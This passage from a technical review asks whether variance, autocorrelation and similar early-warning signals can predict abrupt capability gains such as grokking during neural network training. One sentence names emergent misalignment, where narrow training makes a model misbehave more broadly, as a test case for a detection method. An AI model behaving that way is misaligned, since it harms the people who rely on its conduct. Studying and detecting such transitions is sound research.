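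The variance of this measure across seeds peaked near the boundary between disordered and orderly networks, where training used roughly 40% of the table. The peak grew with the size of the clock. But for the two largest clocks, individual runs near the boundary formed one cluster instead of two, which doesn't fit the table's simple mixture. Bi and colleagues used the variance to characterize a boundary after training on both sides of it, and didn't test whether someone who had seen only one side could have warned of it. Kataria's grokking times also varied most near a boundary, by 18%, but that figure comes from a single setting with five seeds.

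*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differed among five Pythia models trained with different seeds. The predictions became more alike until about step 256, as all the models learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, even though every model kept improving. In the larger models, the predictions then slowly converged again as the ability to learn from examples in the prompt developed.

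A rise in the spread between runs' predictions before a new ability appears can have simpler explanations than an early warning. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models were starting to use context, each in its own way. The learning rate was also increasing for most of that period, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that this may have affected the pattern. They had no runs in which the ability failed to form, so they couldn't tell whether the predictions would have moved apart even without the new ability.

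How much identical runs appear to differ also depends on what is measured. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds of the same size, even though the models agreed only moderately on individual answers. The exceptions were two runs with 410 million parameters, in which the loss spiked and performance dropped. Those runs would have raised the variance across seeds even though no new ability was about to appear, so a warning signal based on variance would need to distinguish runs that gain an ability early from runs that have become unstable.

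### What a rare success foretells, and what it costs to find

Even one successful run at a small size shows that a model of that size can learn the ability from that training data. In the addition task, some runs succeeded at sizes where most failed, and larger models usually succeeded more often. A developer who sees such a success therefore has good reason to think the next, larger model is more likely to gain the ability.

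One success in 50 runs gives little information about how soon most runs will succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.05% to 11%. As models get larger, the rate may climb slowly, jump at the next size (as it did in the addition task between two and three layers), or fall for a while (as it did when the counting models became wider). Even a good estimate of the rate would give only the probability that the developer's single planned large run will succeed.

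A few runs without a success provide only weak reassurance. Five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. If the true rate is 2%, a developer needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Training many copies is affordable for toy models. Each addition run took Zhao and colleagues up to six hours on one graphics processor, so 200 seeds needed at most 1,200 hours per size. The same approach quickly becomes unrealistic for large models. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the data, costs about a hundredth as much to train, so 149 copies would cost about one and a half times as much as the large run. With a hundredth of the parameters and data, 149 copies would cost only about 1.5% as much as the large run, but those models may be too small to gain the ability, however many the developer trained.

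Zhao and colleagues reset part of a finished model, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. But all the copies share the layers that weren't reset, so if the original run was unlucky in those layers, the copies will probably be unlucky too.

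## Which abrupt changes give warning, and which kind occurs in training

The formulas for rising variance and autocorrelation apply to a system that stays in a stable state while conditions slowly change and make that state less stable. Many abrupt changes happen in other ways, and some of them give no warning.

In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) sort abrupt changes by cause. A bifurcation can remove the state that a system was following, noise can push the system out of a state that is still stable, or conditions can change so fast that the system can't keep up. A system can also jump to a second stable state that has become more favourable, and a stable state can become easier to leave because the safe region around it narrows.

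| Cause of the change | The old state beforehand | Variance and autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to a bifurcation | Weakens until it vanishes | Both rise |
| Chance push | Doesn't change | Both stay level until the push |
| Conditions that move too fast | Shifts, but is as stable as before | Both rise, often late |
| Jump between two stable states | Remains stable, but another state becomes more favourable | Little change if the jump comes early |
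| Narrowing of the safe region | Pulls the system back faster, but is easier to leave | Both fall |

### A push from noise

With noise of strength σ = 0.1, the same system, dx/dt = r − x², can jump even if r is held constant instead of lowered. At r = 0.0625, the stable state is at 0.25 and the point of no return is at −0.25. Noise carries the system past that point after about 800 time units on average. Until then, the variance stays at 0.01 and the lag-1 autocorrelation at 0.78. The chance of a jump in the next time unit is about 1 in 800, however long the system has gone without one. Someone who knew the equation could tell that the system was at risk, but not when it would jump.

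In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up to their work on the prosecutor's fallacy, Boettiger and Hastings concede that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance. Both indicators also show the same misleading rise when the system deviates far by chance and then recovers.

Sharma, Dutta and Gupta (2015), in *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression*, simulated a gene whose protein stimulates its own production. Over a range of production rates, the protein level can be stably low or stably high. They compared switches between these levels caused by noise with switches caused by a bifurcation. The usual indicators predicted the switches caused by a bifurcation more easily, and their success depended strongly on the type of noise.

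Researchers have also used the absence of a warning signal as evidence about what caused an abrupt change. Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no rise in variance before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age and concluded that noise had triggered them, according to *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015).

### Conditions that move too fast

Ritchie and Sieber describe a model of peat soil that has a stable state at every fixed air temperature. But if the temperature rises faster than a critical rate, the soil releases a sudden burst of carbon.

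In terms of the ball in the cup, the cup keeps its shape but slides sideways. The faster it moves, the further the ball trails up the back wall, and at high enough speed it goes over the rim. In an equation, the stable state and the point of no return both move at speed v:

dx/dt = 1 − (x − vt)²

If the cup stopped at any moment, the system would recover at a rate of 2, the same as in the original example at r = 1. But measured from the moving cup, with y = x − vt, the equation becomes

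dy/dt = (1 − v) − y²

This is the fold equation with 1 − v in place of r, as Ashwin and colleagues point out for steady movement. At v = 0.9375, the system recovers as slowly as it does at r = 0.0625 in a stationary cup. Above v = 1, it cannot keep up at any position. So if the speed increases slowly, variance and autocorrelation rise in the usual way.

A short burst of movement leaves less time for a signal. Ritchie and Sieber calculated what happens when the cup shifts by three units at a peak speed of about 2.8. Without noise, the system would survive this shift because the burst is brief. When the cup was moving fastest, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and the variance had not noticeably risen. The risk of tipping peaked about 1.5 time units later, after both indicators had risen. This delay was longer when the noise was weaker.

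*Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) describes a simplified model of the Atlantic circulation in which variance and autocorrelation also rose before a collapse of this type. However, the tipping time used in the study was largely a guess, because no formula gives it.

### Two states that both stay stable

Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a large enough ice crystal happens to form. A simple equation for a choice between two stable states is

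dx/dt = x − x³ + b

If b is between about −0.385 and 0.385, there are two stable states, a lower one near −1 and an upper one near 1. The lower state is more favourable when b is negative, the upper one is more favourable when b is positive, and the two are equally favourable at b = 0. As b rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the recovery rate in the lower state falls only from 2.3 to 1.7, with no distinctive change at b = 0.

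Stronger noise leaves less warning. With σ = 0.4, the system leaves the lower state after about 100 time units on average at b = 0, so it will probably jump soon after the upper state becomes more favourable, with hardly any signal. With σ = 0.1, it would practically never jump at b = 0. It stays in the lower state until b approaches 0.385, where that state vanishes in a fold. The classical signals appear as b nears this value, and the recovery rate is down to 0.86 by b = 0.3.

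### When both indicators fall

*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes systems in which the warning signs are reversed. Suppose the cup becomes narrower but no shallower. Its walls get steeper, so the ball returns faster and strays less, but the rim is closer. Narrowing the cup by a factor of k speeds up both recovery and escape by a factor of k².

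If the safe region of the system held at r = 0.0625 halves in width, the variance falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 and the autocorrelation from 0.78 to 0.37. The original system had the same values at r = 1, far from any bifurcation. But the average wait for a jump drops from about 800 time units to 200.

Titus and colleagues simulated a species that needs a minimum population to survive while a competitor takes over its territory. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, yet all 5,000 simulated populations dropped below that minimum. Falling indicators aren't a dependable warning either, because they also fall when the cup gets deeper and the system becomes safer. If the cup gets narrower and shallower at the same time, the two effects on the indicators can cancel out.

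### An earlier test on children

Psychologists applied these ideas to learning long before AI researchers did. Young children usually think that pouring a drink into a narrower glass makes it more, because the liquid stands higher. Later they understand that the amount stays the same. In 1992, Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed testing whether this change is a true discontinuity by looking for eight "catastrophe flags". Their model has the same two stable states as the equation above, with a second control parameter that can merge them into one. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, explain the flags:

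- Sudden jump: the score rises abruptly.
- Bimodality: scores cluster around two values.
- Inaccessibility: scores between the two clusters are rare, because the state between them is unstable.
- Hysteresis: a child switches to the new answer and back to the old one at different points.
- Divergence: two children who start out almost alike and develop under the same conditions end up far apart.
- Anomalous variance: behaviour becomes more variable near the change.
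- Divergence of linear response: a small disturbance causes large swings.
- Critical slowing down: recovery from a disturbance takes longer.

The last three are closest to the warnings that ecologists look for. The first five mostly describe the jump itself or the states on either side of it.

Van der Maas and Molenaar tested 101 children in 11 computer sessions over seven months. Of the 31 children who used both the wrong and the right strategy at some point, 24 improved sharply between two sessions, within three weeks. One child switched strategies during a pause of about 30 seconds. The researchers accept that fast but continuous learning could explain most of these jumps.

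The evidence for anomalous variance was weaker. Children in transition gave inconsistent answers less often than children who were guessing or using irrelevant strategies. But they accounted for 15 of the 27 uses of an unusual strategy, answering "equal" even when the amounts differed. Seven of these children used it just before they began to answer correctly. A hysteresis test, in which an experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a longer and longer sausage and then back, was inconclusive. The researchers did not test for critical slowing down but suggested that reaction times might reveal it.

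Later work tested children with a balance scale. Younger children predict which side will fall by looking only at the weights, while slightly older ones also consider distance from the centre when the weights are equal. *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001) reports finding four of the five flags tested in two experiments, with 314 and 302 children: bimodality, inaccessibility, sudden jumps and hysteresis.

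In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) tried the flags on a neural network trained on the balance scale and found no stage transitions. They concluded that such networks could not reproduce the results from children.

Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their original network showed two clusters of scores but no jumps or hysteresis in 560 test sessions. They then added noise and let the network adjust its attention to weight and distance during each test. The new version showed hysteresis in about 2% of sessions and sudden jumps in about 5%, compared with 2% and 8% of the children in the first experiment. The network's underlying knowledge still came from small, gradual changes to its connection weights.

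The children's jumps were also less convincing than they first appear. As the difference in distance grew and then shrank, 26 children jumped, but 9 also jumped in a control test in which only the shade of the weights changed. Hysteresis occurred in only seven cases, but never in the control test. A few children changed more sharply than the network, so the network's results don't rule out a real discontinuity in some children. They do show that four of these flags can appear in a system that learns gradually.

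Studies of movement came closer to measuring a loss of stability during learning. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, had people learn new patterns of coordination. The patterns that people could hold changed qualitatively, and measurable losses of stability accompanied these changes. Whether the change was abrupt or gradual depended on how well the new pattern fitted those the person already had. Learning can therefore involve a loss of stability, but whether it does in neural networks has to be tested.

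### A training run is not at rest

Every kind of change in the table starts from a system that follows a stable state, whereas training keeps changing a network's weights. Training also often has no obvious control parameter, since the data and the task usually stay the same throughout a run.

The theory could still apply if some weights change much more slowly than others. The slow weights would then act as the control parameter for the fast ones, which could settle into a temporary stable state and later lose it. The classical signals would appear only if the slow weights barely moved in the time the fast ones took to recover. Ashwin and colleagues note that there is no reason to assume such a separation of timescales in any given system, so researchers would have to measure it in a network.

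### Escape from a plateau

An abrupt gain can occur without a stable state. Suppose a skill depends on the product of two weights in different layers, and both start near zero. Changing one has little effect while the other is tiny, so each grows at a rate proportional to the other. They grow exponentially, but at first they are too small to affect the network's answers. The network is then on a plateau, where the loss is almost flat but some direction still lowers it.

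For example, let a hidden component grow by a factor of exp(0.002), or about 0.2%, at each training step, from 0.0001 to its full size of 1. This takes ln(10,000)/0.002, or about 4,600 steps. Each doubling takes ln(2)/0.002, or about 350 steps, including the last one. If the loss is (1 − size)², the run looks like this:

| Step | Size of the hidden component | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
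| 1,150 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 2,300 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 3,450 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 4,260 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4,600 | 1 | 0 |

Halfway through the run, the loss has fallen by only 2%, and most of the drop comes in the last quarter. But the growth rate stays constant, and no stable state weakens. In a real network, growth would level off near full size, which would make the end of the drop more gradual.

The component's hidden growth is the useful warning sign here. A researcher who measured the component at the start and at step 500, when it has reached 0.00027, could calculate its growth rate and predict the drop more than 4,000 steps ahead. A 10% error in the rate would shift the predicted drop by roughly 400 steps.

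The variance can also rise on such a plateau. A random disturbance to the component grows along with it instead of dying away, so deviations from the expected path get larger. Someone who saw the loss fluctuate more and more before the drop could mistake this for critical slowing down, even though the network was never recovering from disturbances.

Barak and colleagues found this kind of hidden growth in their parity experiments and argued that it shows training does not search blindly for the right inputs.

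Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found something similar for grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network on addition in clock arithmetic and worked out how the finished network used sines and cosines to calculate its answers. They then measured how developed this method was in earlier checkpoints and found that it grew before accuracy on unseen problems jumped.

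In both cases, the researchers knew what to measure because they knew the solution, either from the design of the task or from studying the finished network. A developer waiting for an unfamiliar ability has neither advantage. The studies show that a sudden gain can follow a long, measurable build-up, but they don't show how to find the right quantity to measure in advance.

The build-up can also consist of several parts that form one after another. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that, for the copying skill, attention heads that look at the previous token form before the heads that copy the right token. The review calls the resulting gain a phase change, but the order in which the parts form could provide a warning whether or not any state loses its stability.

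### Slowing down near a critical amount of data

The best case for true critical slowing down in grokking comes from a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, studied a classifier that sorts examples into two groups. In an equivalent version of the task, every example consists of d random numbers and has the same correct label, so the correct solution is to ignore the numbers and always give that label.

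The classifier can also memorize by finding a direction in which all N training examples happen to lie on the same side of the origin, though new examples won't reliably do so. When N and d are large, such a direction almost certainly exists if d/N is above 1/2 and almost certainly doesn't if it is below. The classifier always generalizes perfectly in the end if d/N is below this critical value, but never does if d/N is above it, however long it trains.

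Just below the critical value, training stays close to a memorizing solution for a long time before it turns towards the correct one. Beck and colleagues trained on N = 40,000 examples, so the critical value was d = 20,000 numbers per example. The delay they measured between 90% accuracy on the training data and 90% accuracy on new data grew without limit as d/N approached 1/2 from below. The loss on new data also rose before it fell, as in Power and colleagues' experiments.

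The fold equation has a similar delay. If r is slightly negative, the stable state no longer exists, but x still moves very slowly past where that state used to be. This takes about π/√|r| time units, or 31 at r = −0.01 and 314 at r = −0.0001.

Beck and colleagues compare their result to critical slowing down in physics, and the comparison is fair, because the delay grows without limit as d/N approaches the critical value of 1/2. But they fix d/N for each run, and the slowing appears across runs with d/N set closer and closer to that value. The result therefore gives no reason to expect variance and autocorrelation to rise within a run as the jump approaches.

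A long delay would also be an ambiguous warning. Runs with d/N at 0.48 and 0.52 can both spend a long time near a memorizing solution, but only the first will eventually generalize. An indicator that only detects closeness to the critical value would probably flag both.

Beck and colleagues suspect that grokking in other networks also happens near a critical point. This would fit how sensitive Power and colleagues' networks were to the amount of training data, although that sensitivity is also a difference between runs. For the theory to cover warnings within a run, some quantity would have to drift towards a critical value during training.

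### Grokking as a jump between stable states

Rubin and others (2024), whom Beck and colleagues cite, give a competing account of grokking as a first-order phase transition, a term from physics. A physical system tends to minimize its free energy, which combines its energy with the number of ways its parts can be arranged. For a network, the loss can replace the energy, and the number of nearby weight settings with a similar loss can replace the number of arrangements. A memorizing solution and a generalizing one could then be separate minima of the free energy.

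A second-order transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it heats up, should give warning through critical slowing down, because the existing minimum flattens gradually. A first-order transition, such as freezing, should not, because one minimum replaces another as the most favourable state and neither has to flatten. A first-order transition that starts from a small seed of the new state, like the crystal in supercooled water, is a partial exception, because someone who can detect the seed will know of the change before it spreads.

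The rule is too simple for many tipping points. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) observes that tipping points often resemble first-order transitions, although the usual warning signals belong to second-order ones. It seeks an explanation in states that persist after they stop being the most favourable, and in the point at which such a state becomes unstable. In the two-state example, weak noise let the system stay in the lower state until that state vanished in a fold, which produced a warning. Strong noise made the system jump early, with almost no warning.

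Training could plausibly produce both kinds of transition. A network might drift across a broad flat region of the loss until some of its movements begin to reinforce one another, which resembles a second-order transition. Or it might have to find a narrow valley in the loss and then move down it, which resembles a first-order one. There may be no warning before the network finds the valley, but moving down it takes time, and the losses on different examples may begin to fluctuate together before they fall. The analogy is imperfect because a network in training is not in thermal equilibrium and its free energy isn't strictly defined.

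The timing of the jump can help test these accounts. If noise has to carry a network over a single barrier, with the same chance of success at every step, the standard deviation of the waiting time equals its average. In Kataria's grokking experiments, the standard deviation was only 8% of the average in the median setting. It would take a chain of about 150 equal barriers to reduce the spread that much, and passing them one by one would amount to gradual progress. Barak and colleagues' million parity runs also lacked the early successes that a single barrier would produce.

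Plateau escape fits these results better. In the worked example, halving the starting size of the hidden component delays the jump by about 350 steps, or 7.5% of the total. Modest differences in starting weights would therefore produce a spread like the one Kataria found. This match is evidence against a pure chance jump in these small networks, but it doesn't prove that plateau escape is the mechanism, and it provides no evidence about large language models.

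Bi and colleagues found only one cluster near the boundary for their two largest clocks, which also suggests that there aren't two stable solutions there, since those should produce two clusters. Zhao and colleagues found clusters of successful and failed runs in other tasks. These look more like two stable states, but a run still on a plateau when training ends would also count as a failure.

Disturbing the network during the plateau would distinguish between the accounts more directly. Researchers could double the hidden component in the worked example and let training continue. If the network is escaping from a plateau, the extra growth persists and the jump comes about 350 steps earlier. If the network is in a stable state, the disturbance shrinks and the timing of the jump should hardly change. Repeating the disturbance at later checkpoints would show whether recovery takes longer as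 the jump approaches, which critical slowing down predicts.

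## Fluctuations of the loss as a warning signal

The sliding-window method from ecology needs only the loss, which every run already records, whereas disturbing a network at many checkpoints and timing its recovery takes extra training. But in training, variance and autocorrelation also depend on settings that the developer controls and on how evaluators test the model.

### The learning rate moves both indicators

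The learning rate, η, determines how far the weights move at each training step. Suppose that a single weight is a distance x from the value that minimizes the loss, and that the loss around that value forms a bowl, hx²/2. The curvature h measures how steep the bowl is. Each step moves the weight towards the bottom by ηhx. It also adds a random kick, because the network estimates the slope from a small batch of training examples. If the noise in that estimate has variance s², then

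new x = (1 − ηh)x + η × noise

A fraction 1 − ηh of the old deviation survives each step, so this is also the lag-1 autocorrelation. The variance settles where the kicks balance the recovery:

variance = ηs²/(h(2 − ηh))

| Case | η | h | s² | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.053 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.026 |
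| Half the curvature | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.103 |
| Half the learning rate, four times the noise | 0.05 | 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.103 |

Halving the learning rate raises the autocorrelation as much as halving the curvature does, but only halving the curvature makes the state less stable. The lower learning rate produces a false alarm, since it brings the model no nearer to any change. The variance distinguishes the two cases, because it halves with the learning rate rather than rising as it does when the curvature is halved.

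Checking both isn't always enough, because in the last case they rise exactly as they do when the curvature halves. A developer could cause this by halving the learning rate and using batches a quarter of the size. That would be odd in the middle of a run, but gradient noise can also grow for other reasons.

The learning rate routinely changes during training. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, for example, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained a toy network with a learning rate that rose for 2,000 steps and then fell to a twentieth of its peak by step 20,000. Under such a schedule, the simple model predicts a long rise in autocorrelation regardless of what the network is learning.

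Dividing 1 minus the autocorrelation by the learning rate corrects for this and gives back the curvature, which is 0.5 in the third case and 1 in the others. But this works only for the simplest training method. Language models usually train with adaptive optimizers, which scale the steps separately for each weight, so there is no single learning rate to divide by. The correction also requires the autocorrelation of the weight, not of the recorded loss. In this example, the autocorrelation at the starting point is 0.90 for the weight but 0.81 for the loss, and measuring the loss on a different batch at each step lowers its autocorrelation further.

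Measuring recovery directly is cleaner. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026), researchers pushed small networks away from equilibrium and timed how long the displacement took to shrink to 37% of its size. This time was inversely proportional to the distance from a critical setting of the training objective, as theory predicts. Their unit of time already accounted for the learning rate, which affects how many steps recovery takes. In the table's first two cases, a displacement takes 22 and 45 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size, but multiplying the steps by the learning rate gives about 2.2 in both.

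So neural networks can show critical slowing down. But the experiment compared networks near equilibrium under different objectives, and didn't follow one training run as it approached a new ability.

### Noise from the test questions

If evaluators draw fresh questions at each checkpoint, even a model that never changes will get a slightly different score each time. With n questions and a true accuracy of a, the variance from sampling questions is a(1 − a)/n. This variance rises 21-fold as accuracy goes from 1% to 30%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the typical error grows from 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

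An analyst who cuts the series off at 30% accuracy would find a steep rise in variance before the model had mastered the task. The rise would look like a warning but would only reflect accuracy the model had already gained. Asking the same questions every time removes this source of noise. The problem is small on four-option questions, because a model that guesses already scores 25%, where the variance is three-quarters of its maximum.

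Measuring the loss on a fixed text avoids the problem too, but the choice of text affects how much the loss fluctuates. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that a model's predictions of common tokens fluctuate less during training than its predictions of rare ones, so the same model would seem less stable on a text full of rare words.

### Abilities that barely affect the average

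*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows that a model's average loss can fall steadily even while the model gets worse at a particular task. On a fixed sample of text, the loss of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Over the same period, the model's accuracy on a task that requires choosing between two names fell below chance and then recovered. Similarly, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found that training loss fell smoothly while different grammatical abilities improved at different checkpoints.

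*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one way a model can learn skills abruptly while its loss curve stays smooth. If some skills come up in the training text more often than others, the model learns them at different times, and the abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve. A bump in the loss curve can reveal a large transition, but a smooth curve doesn't rule out abrupt gains.

A model can also miss its chance to learn a skill without any visible sign in the loss. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, withheld the material for a particular skill for longer and longer. The longer the delay, the longer the model took to learn the skill, and if the delay lasted past a certain step, the model never learned it. The loss on held-out text fell smoothly throughout.

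These results concern the level of the loss. Its fluctuations might reveal more, but a simple calculation suggests that the signal would be very small. Suppose that a skill matters for 1 token in 1,000, that the loss on those tokens typically fluctuates by 0.5, and that the average loss fluctuates by 0.01. The skill then accounts for 0.25% of the variance of the average loss. If the skill's own variance rose fivefold, as in the earlier fold example, the variance of the average loss would rise by only 1%, which is too little to notice in a real run.

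### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Grokking happens only under some training settings, and finding out which ones work can take thousands of steps per run. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for signs in the early training loss that a run would grok. Their network was about the same size as the one Power and colleagues used, and one of its tasks was addition modulo 97. In a typical successful run, it memorized the training problems in under 300 steps and solved the held-out ones after about 7,000.

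The researchers took the training loss from the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow decline, and computed the variance of what was left. They did this for a grid of learning rates and weight decays (constant pulls on the weights towards zero). They then compared a chart of the variance with a chart of accuracy on the held-back problems at step 10,000. The two charts looked alike, and the researchers concluded that early oscillations can indicate that grokking will follow.

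This statistic is close to the ecologists' variance, but it was measured once per run, near the start, and compared across runs, not tracked for a rise within each run. It therefore predicts whether a network will grok, but not when.

The settings may drive both the oscillations and the outcome. In the simple model above, a higher learning rate alone produces a higher variance. Notsawo and colleagues noticed that large learning rates strengthened the oscillations without leading to grokking, which was most common at small learning rates and small weight decays. They also accept that either stronger or weaker oscillations might be the informative sign. A fairer test would change only the seed between runs and specify in advance whether stronger or weaker oscillations count as an alarm. It would also need longer runs, since a network that would have generalized at step 12,000 counts as a failure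 here.

The oscillations probably have little to do with critical slowing down. By default, each training step used the whole training set, so random sampling of batches can't have caused them. Notsawo and colleagues suspect that the network moves along a valley of the loss surface that is nearly flat in most directions and very steep in a few, and bounces between the steep walls.

In the bowl example, this instability occurs because the bowl becomes too steep for the step size, whereas before a fold bifurcation it becomes too flat. Once ηh exceeds 1, each step overshoots the bottom and the autocorrelation turns negative. As ηh approaches 2, the variance grows without limit. With η = 0.1 and h = 19.9, the variance is more than nine times its starting value, but the autocorrelation is −0.99.

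Larger disturbances also accompany grokking. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites work in which grokking under adaptive optimizers coincided with repeated cycles of stable and unstable training, with spikes in the loss. In the experiments of Notsawo and colleagues, however, such disturbances continued after the network had generalized, so a warning triggered by every spike would produce false alarms after the gain had occurred.

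*Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) argues that a network groks only once the variance of its gradients has built up enough to drive it out of its memorizing solution. If this is right, the build-up could serve as a warning, and tracking it would take little extra computation because adaptive optimizers already keep a running average of squared gradients. But the paper's claim is about what causes grokking, and the build-up would still need to be tested as a warning signal on runs that never grok.

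*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* holds that loss and accuracy give no warning of grokking, and uses curvature instead. Howe includes the oscillation measure among the baselines for his forecasts but does not report a separate score for it.

### Word counts in a small language model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Noah Hong and Tao Hong looked for fluctuations in the text a model generates. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds and up to 600 epochs (passes through the text). At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

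They then divided the words into windows of 21 and counted the correct ones in each. Their main statistic was the index of dispersion, the variance of these counts divided by their average. The index is 1 for rare events that occur independently, and a lower value means the counts are more regular.

The index for correct words began near 1 and ended well below it, while the index for incorrect words began low and rose towards 1. The researchers interpret this "dispersion flip" as a reorganization of the model, from scattered successes to orderly use of words.

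The same flip can occur without any hidden order, simply because a model spells more words correctly. If each of the 21 words is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words has an average of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p). The index is therefore 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.05 to 0.8, the index falls from 0.95 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.8 for incorrect ones.

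Other observations are harder to dismiss. Between epochs 230 and 250, several measures changed together while the loss curves stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters around this time. The number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed, while the correct vocabulary grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400. A burst of new misspellings might therefore come slightly before the main gain in vocabulary. But the researchers place the burst inside the transition and leave the question of early warning to future work. They also had no runs in which the model failed to learn words.

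### Peaks that come with the change

Other studies have found sharp peaks in variance, but the peaks coincided with the abrupt gain, too late to serve as a warning. *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) describes a language model trained on a single problem. The model's accuracy rose abruptly, and the variance in its answer length peaked at the same point. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports the same pattern for the length of solution paths and attributes it to competing strategies temporarily coexisting.

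Like the spread between successful and failed runs, this variance comes from the mixture of old and new strategies. When 1% of the answers follow the new strategy, the variance has reached only 4% of its peak. Looking for the 1% of answers that already work would be easier than detecting so small a rise.

Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, derive a similar peak for variance across training runs. They study networks in which interchangeable parts merge and begin to act as one. When two groups of equal size merge, the variance divided by the squared average peaks once the groups have merged in a third of the runs. This ratio is zero until they merge in the first run, so it can't warn of that first merger.

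Physics also predicts larger fluctuations near a continuous transition, but a real transition can occur without a visible peak in the spread of the loss. Guo and colleagues studied a toy network that compresses 10,000 input features into far fewer dimensions. As they widened the network, it went from representing some of the features to representing all of them. Across 10 seeds, the relative spread of the loss had no peak near this transition, and the spread in the share of represented features rose only mildly below it. This is a weak test, because they averaged each loss over the last 5,000 training steps, which smooths out fluctuations within a run.

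### Losses that rise and fall together

Averaging the loss over examples hides which examples' losses move together. In 2026, Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed using that information, and Hennick explained the idea in an online post. A new ability should affect many examples at once, so as the network starts to move in the direction that produces the ability, the losses on those examples should begin to fluctuate together, possibly before any of them has clearly fallen.

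At regular intervals during training, researchers record the loss on each of a fixed set of probe examples. Over a sliding window, they compute the covariance between every pair of losses, which measures how much the two move together. The eigenvalues of the resulting covariance matrix give the strength of the independent patterns of fluctuation. Researchers summarize the eigenvalues with their variance, called the "spectral heat capacity", and with the participation ratio, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. The participation ratio estimates how many patterns contribute substantially to the fluctuations.

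Suppose four examples have losses that each have a variance of 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are (1, 1, 1, 1). The variance of the eigenvalues is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.8 and each loss still has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues are (3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Their variance is 1.92 and the participation ratio is 16/11.68 = 1.37, so a single pattern dominates.

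In this case the average of the four losses would also reveal the change, since its variance rises from 0.25 to 0.85. But if two of the losses rose whenever the other two fell, with correlations of the same strength, the eigenvalues would be the same and the variance of the average would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. The covariance table would still show the coordinated change, even though the overall loss would fluctuate less.

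Hennick reports that the heat capacity gave early detection with essentially no tuning in all four settings the researchers tried: simple linear networks, grokking, the copying skill, and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly. Hennick regards the heat capacity as the warning signal and the participation ratio as a clue to how localized the change is. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only the losses on the probe examples.

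The researchers already knew about all four transitions and could locate them independently. Howe objects that the work reports no lead time, false alarm rate or comparison with other methods. Howe's own experience with a different spectral measure, which also needed no labels, is a reason for caution. That measure at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice before grokking, but then it raised false alarms on new runs and failed its confirmation test.

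False alarms could arise in several ways. If all the losses swing twice as widely, every eigenvalue quadruples and their variance rises 16-fold, though the examples are no more coordinated than before. The participation ratio doesn't change in this case, so it is a useful check. A general improvement that lowers all the losses during the window also looks like one dominant pattern unless researchers remove the trend first. A short window limits how many eigenvalues can be above zero, whatever the network does. With 100 examples and 20 records, the maximum is 19.

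Hennick warns that the method can't detect a new ability if the probe set contains no examples that the ability affects. A small random sample may be enough for clock arithmetic, where most problems depend on the same skill. But suppose that a new ability in a language model affects only 1 example in 1,000. A random set of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such example, and only a 0.5% chance of including the two needed to see their losses move together. A 95% chance of including two would require about 4,700 examples. Developers can improve these odds by choosing examples for a particular ability, but then they have to know which ability to look for.

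### The standard test on a large model

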